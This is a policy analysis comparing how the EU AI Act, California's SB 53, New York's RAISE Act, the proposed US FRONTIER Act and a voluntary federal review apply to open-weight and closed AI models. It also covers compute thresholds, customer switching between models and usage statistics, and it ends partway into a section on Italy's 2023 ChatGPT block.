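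For a model to qualify as open-source under the AI Act, its provider must use a free and open-source licence, make no money from the model, and publish its architecture, parameters and usage information, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. The provider doesn't have to publish the training code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

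The Commission is stricter about licences. Its guidelines rule out licences that restrict users above a certain size or make some businesses sign a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because large hosting companies need an agreement with Moonshot. Meta's Llama licences probably don't qualify either, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

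The condition about money is harder to apply. The Act's preamble counts paid support and paid platform services as making money from a model, though putting the model in a public repository doesn't count by itself. Zhipu, for example, publishes GLM 5.3 Flash and sells access to it. If offering an optional paid service disqualifies a developer from the exemption, few commercial open developers will qualify.

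### Open models with "systemic risk"

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and such a model loses the exemption however open it is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers must notify the Commission while still developing such a model. They must also evaluate it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

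A model's size is a poor guide to which rules apply, because the EU threshold is based on training operations. A common estimate of these is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. Moonshot's K2, an earlier model than K3, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold.

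Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If that figure is unavailable, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, 10^23 or 10^25 operations. The new provider's documentation, copyright and data duties cover only the modification, but if the original is a systemic-risk model, the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

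Hardly any fine-tuning uses a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider under the guidelines. California's legislative analysts thought that about 200,000 tokens could be enough to change a model's behaviour. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model on that many tokens would take about 5 × 10^17 operations, and a third of its original training compute is about 26 million times as much. The threshold protects a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it also means that someone who removes a model's safeguards with little compute doesn't become a provider. The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission's AI Office will base its enforcement on them.

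### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, into compliance.

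The European Commission may scrutinize Meta early. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025 that the company would not join the voluntary code that the Commission accepts as evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Meta can still comply in other ways, but it has to show that they are adequate.

In July 2026 the EU also adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as some uses in hiring, until December 2027 or later. They left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The amendments made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising products whose maker also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Anthropic's Claude app is one such product. If a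 French company built a chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen, national authorities would presumably supervise the chatbot, while the AI Office would supervise Alibaba.

The Act's labelling rules do not exempt open models. Since August, anyone who provides a new system that generates text, images, audio or video has had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. Because the duty applies to the system, it often falls on the business that builds an application rather than the developer who published the weights.

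### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If such a developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The exemption for smaller developers that Amodei emphasised in 2025 is only partial, because those above the compute threshold must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

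SB 53 makes no exception for open models, but their developers can still comply with it. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it requires them to secure only weights they haven't released. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so an open developer must produce the same report as a closed one. The law does not hold developers responsible for every modified copy, which was a major worry about SB 1047.

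New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act leaves out this prohibition, which resembled the one that open developers had opposed in SB 1047.

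### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds and duties

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a broad draft described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, besides frontier models, the draft covered matters such as workforce development and AI literacy. On 23 July, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier model provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

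The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Committee approval might not have helped much, because none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

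The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers of every size would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, covering its intended uses, any restrictions and the results of any risk assessments. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

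Two larger classes of developer would have further duties. A "large" frontier developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for an independent audit every year, register with the Commerce Department, and usually submit a summary of risks from internal use every three months.

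A "very large" frontier developer is one that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report on its safety work at least every six months. The organisation would judge whether the developer's plan is good enough, while the yearly audit checks whether the developer follows it. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

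Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor from Florida, said the spending test would spare smaller innovators from federal red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A firm counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that has raised billions to train open models but sells very little would therefore stay in the lowest class.

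### Publishing weights as a "substantial modification"

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act has no open-source exemption and requires developers to protect only "nonpublic" weights. SB 53 doesn't specifically mention publication, but the FRONTIER Act lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a "substantial modification", along with adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. A substantial modification is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, one that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

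If a developer sells access to a model for six months and then publishes the weights, the bill would probably require a second report, because the first may have covered only the model with its filters in place. If the developer is very large, the Commerce Department could order an extra outside assessment. The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which changes count. The clause would add work to an open release but wouldn't require the government's permission.

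The bill's wording causes other difficulties for open models. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but doesn't define the term. The term presumably means that a model acts against its operator's wishes, since otherwise every open release would be an incident. The bill is also unclear about whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model must count the original training compute toward its own total. If so, a small firm could become a frontier developer with little work, a problem the EU's one-third rule avoids.

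The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on the same subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the state laws would lapse immediately while the system of verification organisations took years to set up. The first federal safety plans also would not be due until a year after the bill became law. In the meantime, developers of both open and closed models would have fewer duties.

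### What could an emergency order do about a published model?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

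The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify it. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding of danger. The developer could go to court only after a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

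An order to suspend a closed model would be easy to obey. If the model were published, its developer could stop selling access and cancel the next version but couldn't disable other people's copies, so the order's effect would depend largely on whom else it bound.

The bill extends an order to the developer's affiliates and successors, and to anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. The federal rule on court injunctions uses nearly the same phrase. Since *Alemite v. Staff*, a 1930 appeals court decision, courts have generally not applied injunctions to people who act independently of the defendant. By that reasoning, a hosting company that downloaded free weights and never dealt with the developer could keep serving the model.

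A cloud company that shares its revenue with the developer would be easier for regulators to reach. If Moonshot gets the payments it wants from Microsoft, Amazon and Google for hosting K3, those companies will look much more like participants in its business. The "paid weights" that Goldman Sachs expects could therefore make open models easier to regulate.

An order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from releasing a slightly altered copy under a new name. But the provision doesn't add to the people who must obey the order, so a third party who had fine-tuned the model before it was issued could carry on.

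The order might still do some good. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, and a large cloud company might drop a model that the government had called an imminent danger, even if the law didn't require it to. Businesses worried about liability might do the same, but criminals with private servers would be less likely to.

An order would be much more effective before release, but the government might not find out in time because a developer can publish its report at the same time as the weights. A verification organisation would have continuing access to very large developers' work and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but smaller developers would have no such monitor. Requiring developers to file the report a month before publishing weights would fix much of this problem, though it would delay release by a month.

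Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. This is mostly true of closed models too, but the decision matters more for open models because their release is irreversible.

### The unpublished federal review

While the FRONTIER Act waits in Congress, the federal government already reviews some new models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026 after lobbying by AI companies, called for a voluntary framework in which developers share new models with the government for a 30-day review before release. The order disclaims any power to require licences. Just Security, a legal website, notes that the administration would have needed a statute to require them, and that the order relies on none.

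The scheme may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that had watched Anthropic's treatment would not feel free to refuse. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but OpenAI's announcement supports its account of the GPT-5.6 launch.

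The administration finished the framework in early August. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open-weight models from American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the text. If so, this is the clearest advantage any of these rules gives open developers, because a closed developer may wait weeks for approval while an American open developer can publish at any time.

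The exemption is sensible in that the administration wants American alternatives to Chinese open models, and few American open models are close enough to the frontier to need a review. But safety is a reason to include open models, because a review before release is most valuable when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. A 30-day wait also matters less to a developer whose users will keep the weights for years.

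Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that by October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Nobody outside the scheme knows whether the reported exemption would let a developer skip the review if it sold access to a model first and published the weights later. It is also unclear how the government would classify a Chinese open model that an American company had fine-tuned. Companies that haven't read the exemption can't plan releases around it, and the administration could change its terms without telling the public.

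### Five developers under the same rules

The table applies these rules to four companies and a hypothetical American start-up. The start-up publishes its weights under a free licence, has earned $20 million in three years and spent $1.2 billion on development. Developers rarely publish their training computation or development spending, so many entries are inferences, marked as such.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, if passed | Voluntary federal review |
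|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All duties, including those for systemic risk (inferred) | Large developer, if any of its models exceeds 10^26 operations (inferred) | Very large, on the same condition (inferred) | Applies to its leading models |
| Meta | All duties for the largest Llama 3.1 model, from August 2027 | Large developer, if any of its models exceeds 10^26 (inferred) | Very large, on the same condition (inferred) | Open models reportedly exempt; leading closed models probably not (inferred) |
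| Mistral | Lighter duties for free, openly licensed models below 10^25; all duties above it | Probably none, because its models use too little computation (inferred) | Probably none, for the same reason (inferred) | Unknown; the reported exemption is for American companies |
| Moonshot | No exemption for K3, because of its licence; systemic-risk duties if K3 exceeds 10^25 (inferred) | Probably none (inferred) | Probably none (inferred) | Unknown; unlikely to volunteer (inferred) |
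| American open start-up | Lighter duties below 10^25, if it doesn't make money from the model | None below 10^26; model reports and incident reports above it | None below 10^26; model reports and incident reports above it | Reportedly exempt |

The American rules separate these developers mainly by size. Under the FRONTIER Act, Meta would have nearly the same duties as Anthropic, even for a model it gave away. If the start-up's three-year revenue rose to $60 million and it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would count as a large developer and have to pay for audits, as would a closed start-up in the same position. Under SB 53, the extra duties would not apply until its revenue in a single year reached about eight times that amount.

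Moonshot's position is the most uncertain. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2. If it also used three times as many parameters per token and twice as much training data (both multiples are hypothetical), its training would have taken about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. This leading Chinese model would then fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but under none of the American laws in the table, because it would be at less than a fifth of the American threshold.

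### Do compute thresholds still catch the right models?

Legislators chose compute thresholds partly because training computation is easy to define and developers can estimate it before training begins. They expected the most capable models to need the most computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

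This matters because many American duties apply only to models above the threshold. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and Kaplan's "most" allows for one. Anthropic would then have to register under the FRONTIER Act, publish a safety plan and hire a verification organisation. But it would owe no model report for a Claude model below the threshold, and the Commerce Secretary couldn't normally suspend that model, however dangerous it was. The Secretary might be able to restrict it indirectly if Anthropic had trained it on the outputs of a larger model already under an order.

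The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers the leading Claude models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless. The FRONTIER Act is far less flexible. When the Commerce Department reviews the Act's thresholds, it must consider more efficient training methods, which would be a reason to lower them, but it is only allowed to raise them.

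If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. That last figure is barely above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By then, the American threshold would apply only to models far more capable than today's.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in 2024, had warned of this difficulty. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised legislators to provide for replacing the measure a threshold uses as well as updating the number. SB 53 partly does this by having a state department make yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, though legislators would still have to act on them.

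Enforcement is also difficult because outsiders can't easily check a developer's total computation. The FRONTIER Act's registration form covers a developer's owners, addresses and contacts, but not the computation used to develop its models, so a developer would largely decide for itself whether the law applied. Outsiders can make a rough estimate for an open release, which gives the parameter count and sometimes the amount of training data, but they have much less information about Claude.

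A high threshold currently helps most open developers, because they tend to have less computing power than the leading closed companies. But if many of Anthropic's models also fall below it, the American laws create less of a cost difference between open and closed models than their critics assume. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring the leading Claude models back under the laws and would also cover some of the best open models.

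Legislators could instead use development spending to decide which companies the law covers. Anthropic couldn't avoid coverage by training more efficiently, but a small company might distill a capable model from a larger one for a few million dollars and publish the weights without being covered. Only a capability test would show whether that model was dangerous, and someone would have to run the test before release.

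## How readily do customers replace closed models with open ones?

A rule that delays Claude or raises its price helps open models only if the customers who leave Claude as a result switch to an open model. Economists measure this with a diversion ratio, which is the share of customers leaving one product who move to a particular alternative. Competition authorities use diversion ratios to judge whether two merging companies are close rivals.

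### Restricting one closed firm or all of them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government restricts one company's closed model and 100 customers leave. Of these, 50 move to another closed model, 30 move to an open model and 20 use less AI. The diversion ratio to open models is 30%, and rival closed developers gain more customers than open developers do.

If the government restricts every closed developer equally, the 50 customers who wanted another closed model can't avoid the restriction by switching to one. If they divide in the same proportions as the other 50 did, 30 choose an open model and 20 cut back. Open models then gain 60 of the 100 customers, twice as many as before, although nobody's opinion of open models has changed.

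The real gain might be less than double. The fifty preferred a closed alternative for some reason, perhaps its security arrangements, so some of them might not accept an open model. Some of the 100 might not leave at all if every closed model had the same restriction. But the other closed developers would also lose customers, and some of those would choose open models.

The thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act apply to all the leading closed developers. If an emergency order restricted only one model, its customers could still switch to other closed models.

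Customers can also split their work between open and closed models. A company might use an open model for routine summaries and keep Claude for difficult programming, so tokens or spending often measure diversion better than the number of customers does.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to direct evidence. It uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to examine which models lost business when a new one arrived. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took demand mainly from older versions, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without any immediate loss to other models. This suggests that Anthropic's customers did not see other companies' models as close substitutes in 2025. But the study predates the open models of 2026, and customers who ignore a new rival may still switch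 to it if their preferred model becomes unavailable.

### Kimi K3 and the capability gap

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

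K3 did less well on broader tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. That put K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly level with Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8. The open model GLM-5.2 had scored 51. On long office tasks, only Fable 5 scored higher overall, but Artificial Analysis (2026) later reported that K3 took about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 per task. K3's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model invents an answer instead of declining to answer, was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor.

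K3 was further behind at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. That gap would matter to a security firm, but hardly at all to a shop that wants its customers' emails summarised.

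Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average dates from May, before K3, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI had also found a gap of about seven months on a test of interpreting photographs of furniture assembly.

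Government testers disagree to a similar extent. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had placed the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broader set of tests.

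Part of the disagreement may come from whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and those models then score better than they would on unfamiliar work. A business whose tasks are very different from the public tests should probably expect the larger gap.

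Open models are good enough for a large part of the market even if they trail closed models by eight months. Demirer and colleagues found that customers rarely buy the most capable model available. In a ranking of all tokens by the intelligence of the model that handled them, even the token at the 90th percentile came from a model well below the best. Programmers tended to use models near the frontier, while people translating text or writing role-play stories chose much weaker ones. Customers with undemanding work could therefore replace a restricted closed model with an open one and lose little.

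### Running costs

Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens sent to K3 and $15 per million tokens K3 produced. These prices are hard to compare across models because some use far more tokens than others, so Artificial Analysis calculated the average cost of a task in its tests. K3 cost $0.94 a task, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Opus 4.8 $1.80. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives $2.75 for Fable 5.

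A customer could therefore save almost as much by switching from Claude to GPT-5.6 Sol as by switching to K3, and would get a higher-scoring model. The large savings came from weaker open models, with GLM-5.2 costing 32 cents a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 cents.

Competition between hosts did not immediately make Kimi K3 cheaper. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies selling it through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. K3's licence terms for large hosts may have discouraged the kind of undercutting that Zhipu later faced on GLM 5.3 Flash.

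By November, a customer could get most of the best open model's performance for much less money. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* with 341 points on a newer index and cost $1.54 a task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 324 at 18 cents a task, and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 319 at 10 cents.

### Switching, data control and the risk of losing access

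Changing models can be very easy. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway through which businesses send requests to many developers' models. Customers can switch models on this gateway by changing one line of code, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use between models.

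In any given month, more than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used a single model. Most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work, which suggests that they were only trying out alternatives. Gateway customers have chosen a service designed for switching, so they probably switch more than a bank with a direct contract. To switch, the bank would have to repeat its security checks, rewrite some of its instructions to the model and test whether the answers were still reliable.

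Such a bank could decide the effort is worthwhile because it would control its own data, or because nobody could withdraw the model. AISI lists both among the benefits of open models. The second became more attractive after a US government directive in June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

A customer has to do some work to get these benefits. Someone who rents K3 from Moonshot still sends data to Moonshot and depends on its limited computing capacity, which Krywko reports was overwhelmed within three days of launch. But that customer can move to another host.

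Some customers also want fewer refusals. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that K3 accepts many requests that Fable 5 refuses. A law that made closed developers filter requests more strictly could give these customers more reason to switch to open models, even if it cost the developers little money. Those who switched would include researchers with harmless questions as well as the people legislators wanted to stop.

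### What the usage figures measure

The best baseline is *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which combines OpenRouter's figures for May to September 2025 with independent test scores. Open models cost 84% less than closed ones on average and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science, yet they handled only a fifth of tokens. Many customers used a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on the tests.

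Nagle and Yue estimate that moving all such customers to better open models would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. This is a bold extrapolation from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. Customers may also have had good reasons to stay with closed models. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but they could not measure the effect of each separately.

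Open models' share has since grown quickly. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculated that they produced 69% of OpenRouter's tokens by June 2026, counting only models he could classify as open or closed. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports a much lower share for the same month.

| Source | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
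|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, from Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, from Tunguz | June 2026 | 69% | Not given |
| Vercel's gateway | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel's gateway | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

The two services have different customers and count differently. Vercel's shares include only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu develop and serve themselves, so they leave out Qwen, Gemma, gpt-oss and any open model that an independent host supplies. Vercel also calculates spending from list prices, which large customers may not pay.

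Neither service's data includes models that companies run privately, so both undercount open models. They also undercount closed models, because they miss chatbot subscriptions and most direct contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. This missing closed use is very large: OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's own API averaged 8.6 trillion a day that October, according to a16z's *State of AI*. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes it easy to try alternatives, so its 69% is almost certainly too high for the market as a whole.

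Download counts from Hugging Face include models that people run privately, but they don't show how much anyone uses them. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated test may download the same file every night. The site had more than two million public models by 2025, as Gomes notes, and many were modified versions of other models. Closed models have no download counts, so downloads are more useful for comparing the popularity of open developers.

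Company surveys can cover private use and direct contracts, but they usually count organisations rather than the amount of work done with each model. Vercel's customer counts have the same limitation. About one in eight of its enterprise customers had an open model in production in June 2026, but they could be using it for a minor feature or the whole product. Managers may also not know which AI tools their staff use. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

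### Have open models taken customers from closed ones?

A rising share for open models doesn't necessarily mean that closed developers are losing business. Anthropic's share of Vercel's tokens fell from 32% in June to 30% in July, but total volume grew by 59%, so Anthropic's own volume rose by nearly half. Its share of spending rose from 61% to 65%. Part of this growth came from the return of Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that business customers kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions.

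Google's share of tokens fell from 24% to 11%, and its volume dropped by almost 30% even though the market was growing. The decline was concentrated in personal assistants and other consumer services. Most of the lost token share went to DeepSeek, but almost none of the lost spending did, because DeepSeek's tokens are so cheap.

Coding was more divided. DeepSeek handled nearly a third of coding tokens in July, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how capable a model they need for a task, then look for a good price among models that meet that standard. This would mean that DeepSeek and Anthropic's Opus were not really competing with each other.

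K3 and GLM-5.2 may be starting to change that. They accounted for the whole rise in open models' share of spending in July, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Vercel describes the demand for K3 as "new rather than diverted" because older Kimi models lost little use, but that doesn't show whether K3's users would otherwise have paid for Claude.

Where customers go also depends on which cheaper models their current developer sells. OpenAI sells a very cheap model, GPT-5 Nano, which accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added in July. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, costs about two-thirds of the gateway's average price, so a customer who wants to save much more has to leave Anthropic. If both developers raised prices by the same amount, Anthropic might therefore lose more of its customers to open models than OpenAI would.

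### How much adoption does regulation explain?

Small compliance costs are unlikely to explain much of the switch from closed models to open ones. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts selling the same model and found that when a host raised its price by 1%, its token volume fell by slightly more than 1%. Customers should be less willing to change models than hosts, since another host offers the same model. Even if they changed models as readily as hosts, a closed firm that raised its prices by 0.2% to cover compliance costs would lose only about 0.2% of its usage, and only part of that would go to open models.

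Customers who turned down savings of 84% in 2025 are even less likely to leave closed models over a 0.2% difference in price. Tunguz (2025) concluded from OpenRouter's data that "even drastic cost differences do not fully shift demand". Rules that delay a closed model or cut off access to it could have a much larger effect, because they change what the customer gets as well as the price.

The timing doesn't fit an explanation based mainly on regulation. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but open models had only 11% of Vercel's tokens in April. DeepSeek alone then reached 17% in May with its new V4 models, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The June directive against Fable 5 might have added to the growth that month, but the growth had already started.

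Open models' share on one gateway reached 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which warns that the gateway does not represent the whole market. A single day may also be unusual. The rise came more than two weeks before Jacob Coxon's resignation started the autumn's arguments over AI safety, so those arguments can't have caused it. The EU gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, but these also apply to open models, and K3's weights had become available only a few days before that date.

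Buyers' stated reasons mostly support the simpler explanation that open models became good enough, cost less and were easy to adapt. Two Republican House committee chairmen gave much the same reasons in a November 2026 report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Fortune's earlier account of such companies listed price and assurances about data. Regulation may still have influenced some buyers who didn't mention it, because privacy law can make companies want to keep control of their data, and government orders can make them fear losing access.

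Regulation may have had a larger effect on the supply of open models, because American export controls on chips gave Chinese developers a reason to publish their weights. If so, those controls did more for open models than AI safety rules did. But the export controls also held back those developers' own services, so their net effect on competition is hard to judge.

A convincing test would compare customers who lost access to a closed model with similar customers who kept it. If both groups increased their use of open models equally, losing access probably made little difference. Monthly usage totals can't separate out the effect of losing access, because new models, price cuts and government action often come within weeks of one another.

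### Would Chinese developers receive the gain?

For now, customers who move to open models usually move to Chinese ones. The twelve highest-scoring large open models that Artificial Analysis listed in November all came from Chinese developers. Vercel's open-weight figures count only Chinese companies, so they can't show whether American open models are gaining too. CAISI had already reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. It published that evaluation with warnings about censorship and weak security.

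Customers who want to avoid Chinese models can choose a fairly strong open model without returning to OpenAI or Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a Chinese-language comparison of open models of every size, places Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, just behind the leading models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

Chinese developers would gain fewer customers than their models gain users, because people can use an open model without buying access from its developer. Suppose that 24 of the 30 customers who chose an open model when the government restricted one closed firm chose a Chinese model. If 16 of them rented it from an American cloud company, 5 ran it on their own machines and 3 bought access from its developer, Chinese developers would gain only 3 direct customers, plus any licence fees from the hosts.

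A government worried about Chinese companies reading American data would mainly care about the three direct customers. If it feared hidden flaws or censorship in the models, it would care about all 24, because changing hosts does not remove what a model learned in training. American closed developers lose the business in every case. Dario Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese open models would shield companies like his from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

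## What happened when governments restricted leading closed models?

Italy cut its residents off from ChatGPT in 2023, and the US government restricted Anthropic and then OpenAI in 2026. Economists call such cases natural experiments because customers lose access through an outside event rather than by choice, so they should be better evidence about switching than monthly usage totals. Only the June 2026 restriction left much data on where customers went, and most customers in that data moved to another closed model from the same company.

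### Italy's block on ChatGPT, April 2023

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after giving users more information about their data and more control over it.

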